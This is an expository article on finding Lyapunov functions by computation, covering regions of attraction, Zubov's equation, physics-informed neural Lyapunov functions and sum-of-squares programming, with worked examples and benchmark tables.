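# Finding Lyapunov functions by computation: Zubov's equation, sum-of-squares programming and neural certificates

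## Stability, regions of attraction and what a Lyapunov function proves

A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that falls as the system runs and reaches its minimum, zero, at one target state. Finding such a function is enough to prove that the system settles at the target, without solving the equations of motion. Energy is a familiar example, since a swinging pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the general idea in 1892. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) point out in *Global Lyapunov functions* that there is still no general method for finding the function, and that for most systems nobody can write one down by hand. Researchers therefore try to find one by computer, and interest in doing so has grown as engineers hand control of robots and drones to neural networks, which often perform well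 in trials but come with no guarantee.

### Systems, policies and where they settle

The state of a system is the list of numbers that determines what it will do next. For a pendulum, these are its angle and angular velocity. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes, usually a differential equation x' = f(x, u), where x' is the rate of change of the state x and u is the input a motor or operator applies. A policy, or controller, is a rule u = π(x) that picks the input from the state. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) substitutes the policy into the dynamics to get the closed loop x' = f(x, π(x)), which has no free input. If a motor's policy is to always push against a pendulum's motion, the closed loop behaves like a pendulum with extra friction. Stability is a property of the closed loop, so the same machine can be stable under one policy and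 unstable under another.

In much recent work the policy is a neural network, a function built in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and training adjusts the weights. A common choice of nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop never leaves once it is there. The pendulum has one hanging straight down and another balanced upright, but after a small push it stays near only the hanging one. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, calls an equilibrium stable if for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that trajectories starting within δ of it stay within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to it. Convergence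 alone does not imply stability. If a state moves round a circle at speed 1 − cos θ, every trajectory converges to θ = 0, but one that starts slightly past zero travels the whole way round first. Dawson and colleagues define asymptotic stability by convergence alone, but here the term includes both requirements.

Some systems settle into a motion instead of a point. A wound metronome, for example, ends up in the same swing whether it starts with a small push or a large one. An attractor is any set of states to which all nearby trajectories converge, and the simplest case is an asymptotically stable equilibrium. An attractor's region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which trajectories converge to it. For the hanging pendulum with friction, this region contains almost every state, except those from which the pendulum comes to rest exactly upright.

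### A system small enough to see whole

Consider a single number x that changes according to

x' = −x + x³.

Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, uses this system to introduce regions of attraction, and it is simple enough to analyse by looking at signs. The right-hand side is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so these are the equilibria. Between 0 and 1 the cube is smaller than x itself, so x' is negative and the state moves down towards 0: at x = 0.9 the rate is −0.171. Above 1 the cube wins, and at x = 1.1 the rate is +0.231, so the state runs away. The negative side is the mirror image. The equilibrium at 0 is therefore asymptotically stable, those at ±1 are unstable, and the region of attraction of 0 is exactly the interval (−1, 1). (The equation also has an exact solution, which becomes useful with Zubov's equation.)

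Knowing the right answer in advance makes the system a good test for methods that are meant to work when nobody knows it.

### What counts as a Lyapunov function

Put the target at the origin. In continuous time, a Lyapunov function on a region around the origin is a smooth function V with V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 at every other state of the region, and

V'(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0.

The last line is the decrease condition. The gradient ∇V is the vector of slopes of V in each direction, and its product with f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. One can evaluate this rate at a state from the formulas for V and f alone, without computing a trajectory, which is why course notes from Caltech (2011) describe the method as converting a problem about dynamics into one about inequalities.

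For the running example, take V = x². By the chain rule, V' = 2x · x' = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, zero at the three equilibria and positive for |x| > 1.

Many controllers act in discrete time steps, and then the dynamics give the next state directly, x_next = F(x). The decrease condition becomes V(F(x)) − V(x) < 0, which compares two values of V and involves no derivative. In the running example with a time step of 0.1, the state moves from 0.5 to 0.4625 and V falls from 0.25 to about 0.214.

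Some authors, including Alfarano and colleagues, require only V' ≤ 0. This is useful for a pendulum with friction, whose energy changes at the rate −b times the squared angular velocity, where b is the friction coefficient. The rate is zero at the top of every swing, when the pendulum is momentarily still. By a theorem of Joseph LaSalle from around 1960, bounded trajectories in such cases converge to the largest set inside {V' = 0} that the system can stay in forever. A pendulum at the top of a swing does not stay there, so this set contains only the equilibria.

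A system can also have many Lyapunov functions. For the system x₁' = −x₁, x₂' = −x₂, the function a₁x₁² + a₂x₂² works for every positive a₁ and a₂. Having many valid functions makes it easier to find one.

### Why decrease proves convergence

The proof applies to a sublevel set S, the set of states where V is at most a chosen value c. This set must be closed and bounded, and the decrease condition must hold at every state in it except the origin.

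A trajectory that starts in S cannot leave, because V would have to rise above c, and V decreases as long as the trajectory is in S. A set with this property is called forward invariant.

Stanford's *Basic Lyapunov theory* (2009) proves by contradiction that the trajectory also converges to the origin. Since V decreases and cannot go below zero, it tends to some limit. Suppose the limit is a positive number m. Then the trajectory stays in the shell of states where V lies between m and its starting value. The shell is closed and bounded and does not contain the origin, so V' has a largest value −a on it, which is negative. Then V decreases at a rate of at least a and would eventually become negative, which is impossible. So V tends to zero, and since V is zero only at the origin, the trajectory converges to the origin. All of S therefore belongs to the region of attraction.

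In the running example, c = 0.81 gives the interval [−0.9, 0.9]. Where V is between 0.01 and 0.81, V' is at most −0.0198, so any trajectory that starts in the interval gets within 0.1 of the origin in at most about 40 time units. The true time from 0.9 is about 3, so the bound is crude, but deriving it didn't require solving the equation. The same argument works for every c below 1, and together these intervals fill (−1, 1), so here V = x² recovers the whole region of attraction.

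The argument proves a fact about the equation, which applies to a real device only to the extent that the equation describes the device accurately. Tedrake replaces x³ with αx³, where α is known only to lie between 3/4 and 3/2. The same function, up to a constant factor, then guarantees convergence only for |x| < √(2/3), about 0.82.

### Decrease on a box is not enough

Software that checks inequalities usually works on boxes, which are defined by a range for each coordinate. Verifying the decrease condition everywhere in a box does not prove that every trajectory starting there converges. A trajectory can leave the box while V is still decreasing, and nothing has been proved about the trajectory outside the box.

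One dimension is too simple to exhibit the failure. Decrease on an interval around 0 rules out any other equilibrium there, so on each side the state can only move inwards. With two dimensions there is room to escape. The course slides *Exponential Stability & Region of Attraction* give this system:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂.

Think of x₁ as the position of a mass and x₂ as its velocity. The spring pulls the mass back when it is close and pushes it away once |x₁| exceeds √3, and there is friction. The slides use

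V = (3/2)x₁² − x₁⁴/6 + x₁x₂ + x₂², V' = −x₁²(1 − x₁²/3) − x₂².

V is positive and V' is negative everywhere in the strip |x₁| < √3 except at the origin, so the same is true in any box inside the strip. If the mass starts at x₁ = 1.5 with velocity 5, V is initially about 35.0. About 0.05 time units later, the mass crosses x₁ = √3 with a velocity of about 4.8, and V has fallen to about 33.9, as the decrease condition requires. Past that line the spring pushes outwards. Friction can slow the mass but cannot stop it, because at low velocity the spring's push exceeds the friction, so the mass never returns.

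We can fix this by finding the lowest value V takes on the edge of the strip, which is 2.25. A trajectory that starts inside the strip with V below 2.25 cannot reach the edge, since V would have to rise. At x₁ = 0 this admits velocities up to 1.5, well below 5. But V is also below 2.25 at distant states such as (3, −1.5), where the term −x₁⁴/6 makes it negative. This is why *SCORE* (2026), a paper on statistical estimates of regions of attraction, specifies the connected piece of the sublevel set that contains the origin, and requires that piece to be closed and bounded. *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Function for Outer Approximation* (2021), which treats attractors that need not be points, likewise requires the sublevel set to lie in the interior of the region where the conditions hold.

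Keeping the sublevel set away from the edge can leave out much of the region. The alternative is to let the set run into the edge and check that trajectories there point inwards. In another example from *Exponential Stability & Region of Attraction*, the decrease condition holds only for |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1. The largest sublevel set that fits in this strip is V ≤ 1. Checking the direction of motion along the edges allows the part of V ≤ 10 inside the strip, which has about four times the area. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, apply the same test to the faces of a box when they verify neural controllers.

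### Quadratic functions from linearisation

For one class of systems there is a recipe. If the dynamics are linear, x' = Ax for a matrix A, and the origin is asymptotically stable, choose any positive definite matrix Q (the identity will do) and solve

PA + AᵀP = −Q

for P. Schuster proves that a unique positive definite solution always exists, and V = xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function with V' = −xᵀQx. Standard numerical packages solve the equation directly.

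A nonlinear system looks linear close to an equilibrium. Write f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A holds the slopes of f at the origin and g is the remainder. With the same P,

V' = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).

For smooth f, the remainder shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance to the origin, so the second term shrinks at least as fast as its cube, while the first is quadratic. Close enough to the origin, the first term therefore dominates and V' is negative. In the running example, A = −1, so choosing Q = 1 gives P = 1/2 and V = x²/2, which is the earlier function up to a constant factor.

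How close is close enough depends on g, and P contains no information about g. The running example doesn't show how poorly a quadratic V can fit the region of attraction, because on a line both the region and the sublevel sets are symmetric intervals. In the plane the sublevel sets of xᵀPx are ellipses, and real regions of attraction seldom are. The slides work through a system whose true region is bounded by a closed orbit (it is the van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustained oscillation, run backwards in time). Linearisation gives V = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂². A rough bound on V' certifies the level 0.618, and a more careful one gives 0.803. The largest ellipse that fits where V' is negative has level 2.25 and more than three and a half times the area of the first. It reaches |x₁| ≈ 1.34, whereas the true region extends to about 2. Closing that gap requires a different V, because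 this ellipse already touches states where V' = 0 and better bounds cannot enlarge it.

Linearisation can also be inconclusive. Every solution of x' = −x³ converges to 0, but the system's linearisation at 0 is x' = 0, whose solutions are constant.

### Finding, proving, enlarging

In the van der Pol example, solving a matrix equation gave V, bounding V' gave the proof, and improving the bounds gave larger regions. A method can be good at one of these tasks and useless at another.

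A search for a Lyapunov function produces a candidate, a function that might satisfy the conditions. The candidate becomes a certificate once it is proved to satisfy them at every state of a stated region. Tedrake notes that this proof is hard even for a given candidate if V' is a complicated function of many variables. Evaluating V' at many sample points does not establish its sign between them without a further assumption about how fast it can vary. At the equilibrium, V' is zero and any numerical margin vanishes, so verifiers often leave a small neighbourhood around it unchecked, called an exclusion zone. *SCORE* assumes that a separate local analysis has already covered this zone. Without that analysis, the certificate shows that trajectories reach the zone but not what happens inside it.

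Enlarging the certified region means covering more of the true region of attraction by raising the level c, changing V or, when the policy is also being designed, changing the policy. *Regions of Attraction Approximation Using Individual Invariance* (2018) treats this as a separate problem, to be solved after finding V. A certificate can be valid even if it covers only a tiny region, so a claim that a method succeeded means little without the size of the region it certified.

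One might hope that theory would help with the finding. Mathematicians from the 1930s onwards proved converse theorems, which guarantee that large classes of stable systems do have Lyapunov functions. The trouble is in how the proofs build them. The version in the Stanford notes assumes that trajectories converge exponentially fast and defines

V(z) = ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖² dt,

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at z. This is the total squared distance from the origin accumulated over the whole future. As the state moves along, the part already travelled drops out of the integral, so V' = −‖z‖² and the decrease condition holds automatically. In the language of optimal control V is a value function, the total future cost from each starting state, with squared distance as the cost. But evaluating it takes the trajectories from every starting state, for all time, and a Lyapunov function was supposed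 to make those unnecessary.

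## Zubov's equation: describing the whole region of attraction exactly

The Lyapunov function defined by the integral in the converse theorem also satisfies a differential equation involving only the state, the dynamics and the function itself, so solving that equation would give the function without computing trajectories. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov, whose book on Lyapunov's methods appeared in English in the early 1960s, found a version of the equation whose solution also gives the boundary of the region of attraction.

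### The theorem and where it comes from

Choose a function Ψ that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. It must be continuous on the whole state space and stay above some positive number once the state is away from the origin. Zubov's theorem says that an open set D around the origin is the region of attraction if and only if, for some such Ψ, there is a continuous function W on D with these properties:

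- W(0) = 0, and 0 < W(x) < 1 at every other state of D
- W(x) tends to 1 as x approaches the boundary of D or goes to infinity
- ∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

The last line replaces the usual inequality with an equation, and only one W satisfies it once Ψ is fixed. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) proves this uniqueness under mild conditions, for generalised solutions that may have kinks.

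To derive the equation, start from the total of Ψ along the trajectory x(t) from x:

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ Ψ(x(t)) dt.

As before, V' = −Ψ. If x is in the region of attraction, the trajectory converges and the total is finite, provided Ψ vanishes fast enough near the origin. If x is outside, the trajectory never comes close to the origin, so Ψ stays above a positive number and the total is infinite. Between the two, V grows without limit as x approaches the boundary, because trajectories from there take longer and longer to get near the origin. So V already separates the region from everything else, but it does so with an infinite value, which is awkward to compute with. Setting W = 1 − exp(−V) squeezes the range from 0 to infinity into the range from 0 to 1, and the chain rule gives

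W' = exp(−V) V' = −(1 − W)Ψ.

For the other direction, suppose some D and W satisfy the conditions. For any c below 1, the set where W ≤ c is closed and bounded and W decreases on it, so the earlier convergence proof applies. These sets together fill D, so every state in D converges. A state outside D cannot converge, because its trajectory would have to enter D through the boundary, where −ln(1 − W) is infinite. This quantity falls only at the finite rate Ψ, so it could never become finite.

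### The running example, solved

For x' = −x + x³, take Ψ = 2x². The equation for V is

(dV/dx)(−x + x³) = −2x², so dV/dx = 2x/(1 − x²).

Integrating from V(0) = 0 gives V = −ln(1 − x²), and therefore W = x², the function guessed earlier. W reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1, where the region of attraction ends.

The exact solution of the dynamics confirms the result. From a starting state x₀,

x(t)² = x₀²e^(−2t) / (1 − x₀² + x₀²e^(−2t)),

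and integrating 2x(t)² over all time gives −ln(1 − x₀²) when |x₀| < 1. From 0.9 the total is about 1.66. From exactly 1 the state stays put and the total grows by 2 per unit of time forever. From 1.1 the state runs off to infinity after about 0.88 time units, and the total is infinite by then.

A different Ψ gives a different W with the same region of attraction. Liu and colleagues solve this system with Ψ = αx² for a positive constant α and get W = 1 − (1 − x²)^(α/2). With α = 1 the graph is a semicircle, infinitely steep at ±1. With α = 2 it is the parabola above, and with α = 4 it flattens out as it reaches the boundary. At x = 0.9, the three values of W are about 0.56, 0.81 and 0.96.

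Not every Ψ works. For x' = −x³, the system on which linearisation was inconclusive, the integral with Ψ = x² diverges from every state except the origin because trajectories converge too slowly. Taking Ψ = x⁴ gives V = x²/2, which is valid everywhere.

The equation also has solutions that give no information about stability. The constant function W = 1 satisfies it at every state of every system, since both sides are zero. The condition W(0) = 0 rules out that solution, so a numerical method has to enforce this condition.

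### Power series and rational functions

Nobody can solve the equation in closed form outside simple cases (Valmorbida and Anderson, 2016, *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Invariant Sets and Rational Lyapunov Functions*). Solutions near the equilibrium are easier to find, and they give estimates of the region. Zubov wrote the solution as a power series and matched terms of equal degree on both sides of the equation. The degree-two terms reproduce the matrix equation from linearisation, and each higher degree gives linear equations for its own coefficients.

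In practice the series has to be cut off after finitely many terms. In the running example, V = x² + x⁴/2 + x⁶/3 + … is infinite at x = 1, but its first three terms add up to only 1.83 there. A truncated series therefore no longer shows where the region ends, and one has to check the decrease condition to find out, as with any other candidate.

Adding terms can even shrink the certified region. If the sign of the cubic term is flipped, so that x' = −x − x³, every trajectory converges. With Ψ = 2x², the exact solution is V = ln(1 + x²) = x² − x⁴/2 + x⁶/3 − …, a series that diverges for |x| > 1. Its first term is a valid Lyapunov function on the whole line. The sum of the first two terms stops increasing at |x| = 1, so it certifies only the interval (−1, 1).

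In 1985, Anthony Vannelli and Mathukumalli Vidyasagar worked with V instead of W and introduced the term maximal Lyapunov function for one that goes to infinity at the boundary of the region. A ratio of polynomials can go to infinity at a finite distance, where its denominator reaches zero, but a polynomial cannot. In the running example, x²/(1 − x²) is a Lyapunov function on (−1, 1), and its denominator is zero at exactly ±1. Their algorithm searches for such a ratio and takes the zeros of the denominator as the edge of the estimated region.

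On harder systems the approximation can be poor. Liu and colleagues revisited the 1985 paper's model of two connected power generators. The rational function published there gave a smaller region than a sixth-degree polynomial from sum-of-squares programming, a method that searches over polynomials by convex optimisation. Their verification software also failed to confirm the rational function's sublevel set.

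### Training a network to satisfy the equation

A physics-informed neural network is a network trained to satisfy a differential equation. Its inputs here are the coordinates of the state, its output is W_N, an estimate of W, and the same software that trains the network can compute the gradient ∇W_N exactly. At any state one can therefore evaluate the residual,

∇W_N · f + Ψ(1 − W_N),

which is zero wherever the network satisfies Zubov's equation. Training minimises the average squared residual over many states, and this requires no trajectories.

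The constant function W = 1 has zero residual everywhere, so the loss needs terms besides the residual. A boundary term penalises departures from W(0) = 0 and from W = 1 at states known to lie outside the region of attraction. An optional data term compares the network's output with values obtained by simulation. In *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) compute these values by adding up the squared distance from the origin along a trajectory. They stop when the state is within 0.001 of the origin or the total passes 200, which they treat as infinite.

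They convert the total with W = tanh(αV) instead of the exponential. This also maps 0 to 0 and infinity to 1. If V' = −‖x‖², it gives

∇W · f = −α‖x‖²(1 + W)(1 − W),

which is Zubov's equation with Ψ = α(1 + W)‖x‖². The constant α decides which totals the network can tell apart. With their choice of 0.1, a total of 10 becomes 0.76 and a total of 30 becomes 0.995, so beyond that point everything looks much like the outside.

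The same paper tests what the data and the equation each contribute, using the reversed van der Pol oscillator. One set of networks learned only from 90,000 simulated values, which took roughly half an hour to generate. A second set used only the equation, and a third used the equation plus 900 simulated values. For the deepest network, with three layers of ten units, the verified sets covered 95.0% of the true region with data alone, 93.4% with the equation alone and 96.3% with the combination. The combination did best at all three network sizes, while the equation alone beat the data alone only at the smallest. So the equation mostly reduces the amount of simulated data needed, since networks trained with it and 1% of the values did slightly better than networks trained on all the values without it. However, the paper gives only one figure per setting, and some of the gaps are small.

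### Why the result is only a candidate

Training leaves some residual and measures it only at sampled states. Liu and colleagues prove that if the residual and boundary errors shrink to zero everywhere, the approximations converge to W. But a network can be close to W and still break the decrease condition, because that condition depends on the network's slope. In the running example, x² + 0.01 sin(300x) is within 0.01 of the true W at every state. But its slope is off by as much as 3, and the slope of x² is never more than 2 inside the region, so the function rises and falls many times between 0 and 1.

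Decrease is hardest to guarantee near the boundary. In the running example, Zubov's equation requires a decrease of 2x²(1 − x²), which is 0.375 at x = 0.5, 0.039 at 0.99 and 0.004 at 0.999. If we know only that a network's residual stays below 0.1, decrease is guaranteed only from about x = 0.23 to x = 0.97. Extending the guarantee to 0.999 would require a residual 25 times smaller.

A further difficulty arises in two dimensions. A closed orbit bounds the region of attraction of the reversed van der Pol oscillator, and a state on this orbit keeps moving while the exact W stays at 1. Just inside the orbit, trajectories run almost parallel to the level sets of W. If the learned level sets tilt slightly, some trajectories cross them in the wrong direction.

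The lower limit of 0.23 reflects a weakness at the origin, where the required decrease also vanishes. Liu and colleagues cover that part with the quadratic function from linearisation, and then combine the two functions. Suppose the quadratic function certifies a small ellipse. An automated solver then has to prove three facts about the network and two levels c₁ < c₂:

- wherever W_N is between c₁ and c₂, it decreases at some minimum rate ε
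- the set W_N ≤ c₁ lies inside the ellipse
- the set W_N ≤ c₂ does not touch the edge of the box on which the network was trained

A trajectory that starts with W_N ≤ c₂ then reaches the ellipse within (c₂ − c₁)/ε time units, and the quadratic function guarantees that it converges to the origin from there, so no region around the origin has to be excluded. The solver checks a bound on the slopes of the nonlinear remainder instead of the decrease condition itself, because the bound still holds with a margin at the origin.

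### How much of the region the networks certify

With exact solutions, c₂ could be arbitrarily close to 1. The table gives the levels that Liu and colleagues could prove for networks with two layers of 30 units, and the share of the true region that each certified set covers. Increasing μ makes the van der Pol oscillator stiffer, with a mix of fast and slow motion.

| System | Proved level c₂ | Network | Sum-of-squares, degree 6 |
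|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed van der Pol, μ = 1 | 0.898 | 95.64% | 94.17% |
| Reversed van der Pol, μ = 3 | 0.640 | 85.12% | 70.88% |
| Two-machine power system | 0.742 | 82.52% | 18.53% |

The two methods nearly tie in the first row. *LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the software behind these results, reports 94.78% for the same system, so the network's lead is about as large as the difference between the two papers' figures. The lead at μ = 3 is real. Some of the gap on the power system arises because the system contains a sine, which the network handles directly but the polynomial method had to replace with a Taylor expansion, although raising the polynomial degree did not seem to help.

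LyZNet runs the whole sequence: it certifies an ellipse, enlarges it as far as a quadratic function allows, trains the network and finds the largest level it can prove. Its developers also tried Fossil 2.0, another program for training and verifying neural Lyapunov functions, on the van der Pol system. Fossil certified a smaller region than LyZNet's quadratic function did. They attribute the difference to Zubov's equation, since training on the inequality V' < 0 gives a network no reason to reach for the boundary. (Li, Zhong and colleagues use the equation for a related purpose, to choose training states for neural controllers.)

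Network size is the main limit. Training each network in the table took about eight minutes on a laptop, and verification took between seven minutes and an hour. In the earlier comparison on the van der Pol oscillator, verifying the best network took almost seven hours, compared with half a minute for the smallest network trained the same way. A larger network can fit W more closely and still give a smaller certified region if the solver cannot finish.

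The difficulty grows with dimension. On a ten-dimensional test system, Liu and colleagues had to keep the network small enough to verify, and it certified a smaller region than a quadratic function did. They did handle a twenty-dimensional system, but only because it could be split into ten weakly coupled van der Pol oscillators. They trained a separate network for each oscillator and then bounded the effect of the coupling. Training took about 7.5 hours and verification about 13 hours.

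### Systems with a free input

So far we have fixed the closed loop. If the input u is still free, a modified Zubov equation describes the null-controllability set, the set of states from which some input can bring the system to the origin.

Let the dynamics be x' = f(x) + g(x)u, and charge a running cost q(x) + uᵀRu, where q is positive away from the origin and R is a positive definite matrix. Let V(x) be the smallest total cost of reaching the origin from x. It satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the basic equation of optimal control:

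min over u of { ∇V · (f + gu) + q + uᵀRu } = 0.

Substituting W = 1 − exp(−V) gives

min over u of { ∇W · (f + gu) + (1 − W)(q + uᵀRu) } = 0,

which is Zubov's equation with the cost in place of Ψ and the best input in place of a fixed policy. The null-controllability set is where W < 1. A smooth solution is also a control Lyapunov function, one that some available input can always make decrease.

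With an input added, the running example becomes x' = −x + x³ + u. If the cost is x² + u², solving the equation gives the closed loop x' = −x√(1 + (1 − x²)²), which converges to the origin from every state. At x = 1, which is an equilibrium when there is no input, the best input is −1.

*Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2024) trains networks on this equation. Data are harder to obtain here because each value requires solving an optimal control problem. On a van der Pol oscillator with an input, the solver succeeded from at most about half of 3,000 random starting states. Including the equation in training compensated for this: the resulting network extended to a box more than four times as wide as the one that supplied the data, while a network trained on the values alone did not. The certified set was also clearly larger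 than those from sum-of-squares and rational functions, although the paper shows this only in plots.

Quadratic functions did surprisingly well in the same experiments. Other researchers had trained a network with 1,545 parameters as a local control Lyapunov function for an inverted pendulum, but Liu and colleagues proved in 10 milliseconds that a quadratic function works from every state. These results assume that inputs can be any size, whereas a real motor has a maximum force. The paper leaves bounded inputs to future work.

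### Adding a safe set

A robot should reach its target without hitting a wall. Meng and Liu (2025), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation*, look for the states from which trajectories converge without touching an obstacle. They let Ψ go to infinity at the edge of the safe set, so that V is infinite at states whose trajectories hit an obstacle or never converge. The boundary condition becomes W = 1 on that edge.

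Ψ has to grow fast enough near the walls that its total along a trajectory goes to infinity as the starting state approaches them. For example, every trajectory of x' = −x converges, and suppose there are walls at ±1. The function −x² ln(1 − x²) goes to infinity at the walls, but its total along a trajectory approaches only 0.5 as the starting state approaches 1, so W would not tend to 1 there. With Ψ = 2x²/(1 − x²), the total is −ln(1 − x²), which goes to infinity, and W = x².

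That is also the solution of the running example. An infinite Ψ is no easier to compute with than an infinite V, so Meng and Liu multiply both Ψ and the dynamics by a factor that vanishes at the obstacles. This slows the motion near them without changing its path. Here the factor is 1 − x², which turns x' = −x into the running example, x' = −x + x³, so the two solutions match. The walls become equilibria, and the safe region of the old system is the ordinary region of attraction of the new one. Existing software such as LyZNet can train the network, and the solver then checks the decrease condition against the original dynamics.

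They test the method on the van der Pol oscillator with one and two round obstacles and on the power system with two and four obstacles. For the oscillator, training took about ten minutes and verification took between five and twelve. The paper plots the certified sets but does not report what fraction of the true safe region they cover. The solver could not verify a thin layer along the edge of the safe set. Meng and Liu attribute the conservative results to slow dynamics near the boundary, where W is hard to distinguish from 1 and its gradient is sensitive to numerical error.

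## Sum-of-squares programming: turning the search into convex optimisation

When the dynamics and a candidate V are both polynomials, V' is a polynomial too. Checking V then requires showing that V and −V' are never negative. Cunis and Legat explain in *Sequential sum-of-squares programming for analysis of nonlinear systems* (2022) that deciding whether a polynomial is never negative is computationally hard. Sum-of-squares programming instead uses a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, and the same computation can also find V.

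### Sums of squares and the Gram matrix

A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals q₁² + … + q_m² for some polynomials q₁, …, q_m. It is then obviously never negative. For example,

x⁴ − x² + 1 = (1 − x²)² + x².

To find such a decomposition, list the monomials up to half the degree, here z = (1, x, x²), and write the polynomial as zᵀQz, where Q is a symmetric matrix called a Gram matrix. There are many choices of Q, because x·x and 1·x² are the same monomial. In this example, every value of λ in the following matrix gives the same polynomial:

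| | 1 | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | −λ |
| **x** | 0 | 2λ − 1 | 0 |
| **x²** | −λ | 0 | 1 |

A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when at least one of its Gram matrices is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Such a matrix factors as Q = LᵀL, so zᵀQz = ‖Lz‖², which is a sum of squares. Here Q is positive semidefinite for any λ from 1/2 to 1, and λ = 1 gives the decomposition above. The most obvious choice, λ = 0, gives the same polynomial but puts −1 on the diagonal, so Q is not positive semidefinite.

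Finding a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy given linear equations is a semidefinite programme. The problem is convex because the average of two solutions is also a solution, so a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum. Cunis and Legat credit the reduction to Pablo Parrilo, who developed it in his 2000 doctoral thesis.

The coefficients of V can be unknowns as well. Since V' = ∇V · f depends linearly on them, the two conditions

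- V − ε‖x‖² is a sum of squares
- −V' − ε‖x‖² is a sum of squares

still give linear equations, and the solver looks for V and both Gram matrices at once. Antonis Papachristodoulou and Stephen Prajna showed how to construct Lyapunov functions this way in 2002. The small positive constant ε is there because a sum of squares can be zero away from the origin, where a Lyapunov function and its rate of decrease cannot. It also keeps every sublevel set of V bounded.

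### Restricting the decrease condition to a region

These conditions require V to decrease everywhere, so they can succeed only if every trajectory converges. In the running example with V = x², −V' = 2x² − 2x⁴ is negative beyond ±1. To require decrease only where V ≤ γ, we look for a second sum of squares s, called a multiplier, such that

−V' − s(γ − V)

is a sum of squares. Wherever V ≤ γ, the product s(γ − V) is at least zero, so −V' must be too. Outside that set the product is zero or negative, and −V' may be negative as well.

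In the running example, s = 2x² gives

−V' − 2x²(γ − x²) = 2(1 − γ)x².

This is positive away from the origin for every γ below 1, so the method certifies every interval [−√γ, √γ] inside the region of attraction. No multiplier works for γ above 1, because V then increases at some states in the interval.

In *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Union Theorem in Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Biswas, Ignatyev and colleagues (2023) derive the multiplier condition from the Positivstellensatz. This theorem guarantees that if a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution, an algebraic identity proves it. Here the system describes a state with V ≤ γ at which V fails to decrease. The general identity has too many unknown products for a solver, so they set some of its polynomials to zero and fix others. The resulting condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a set can be valid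 even if no multiplier of this form exists.

For a fixed V, the largest γ is easy to find by bisection. The product of γ and s is not linear in the unknowns, but once γ is fixed, the problem is an ordinary semidefinite programme. Bisection tries a value of γ, moves up if the solver succeeds and down if it fails, and halves the gap between the upper and lower bounds each time.

### Searching for V and the multiplier together

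Getting a large region usually requires changing V as well, and the condition then contains sV, a product of two unknowns. Constraints on products are not convex in general. For example, the points (a, b) = (4, 1/4) and (1/4, 4) both satisfy ab ≤ 1, but their average does not.

The usual remedy is to alternate, finding a multiplier for the current V and then the best V for that multiplier. Each step is convex, but the sequence can stall. In the running example, fix γ = 1 and let V = ax² and s = bx². Then

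−V' − s(1 − V) = (2a − b)x² + a(b − 2)x⁴,

which is a sum of squares exactly when 2 ≤ b ≤ 2a. The certified interval is |x| ≤ 1/√a, so we want a as close to 1 as possible.

Suppose the search starts from a = 4, which certifies |x| ≤ 0.5. Any b from 2 to 8 is a valid multiplier. If the solver returns the middle value, 5, the next step can lower a to 2.5. Repeating this lowers a to 1.75 and then 1.375, and over the three steps the certified bound on |x| grows to 0.63, 0.76 and 0.85. But if the solver returns b = 8, a cannot go below 4, and the search stops with only half the region certified. In this small example the valid pairs (a, b) form a convex set, so a search over both numbers at once would not get stuck.

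In higher dimensions we also need a way to compare the sizes of regions. Biswas and colleagues use a shape function p, such as the equation of an ellipsoid, and maximise the β for which the set p ≤ β fits inside V ≤ γ. This adds another multiplier, and the choice of p affects the answer. One symmetric shape fits a lopsided region badly, because it stops growing when it reaches the nearest edge. Biswas and colleagues therefore propose using several shapes and finding a single polynomial V whose set V ≤ γ covers them all.

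Olucak and Cunis (2026), in *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm*, update both unknowns at once. They replace sV with its linear approximation around the current guess (s₀, V₀), s₀V + sV₀ − s₀V₀, and solve the resulting convex problem. The solution satisfies the true condition only approximately, so the algorithm also measures how much each constraint is violated. It accepts a step only if the step reduces this violation or improves the objective, and otherwise shortens or corrects it. Cunis and Legat earlier proposed a version with simpler subproblems.

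Their two region-of-attraction benchmarks are a seven-state model of an F/A-18 fighter under its flight control laws and a robot arm with up to twelve links, each of which adds two states.

| Benchmark | States | Sequential method | Alternating search |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 | 7 | 19 iterations, 52.5 s | stopped after 100 iterations, 277 s |
| Robot arm | 4 | 7 iterations, 0.2 s | 23 iterations, 1.3 s |
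| Robot arm | 12 | 11 iterations, 29 s | 23 iterations, 42 s |
| Robot arm | 24 | 11 iterations, 5,812 s | 50 iterations, 36,668 s |

On the F/A-18, the alternating search also stopped far from a good answer. The objective was to match V to a polynomial describing a given safe set, and its final error was 4,557, compared with 2.42 for the sequential method. On the robot arm, both methods reached nearly the same result, but the sequential method took 54% less time on average.

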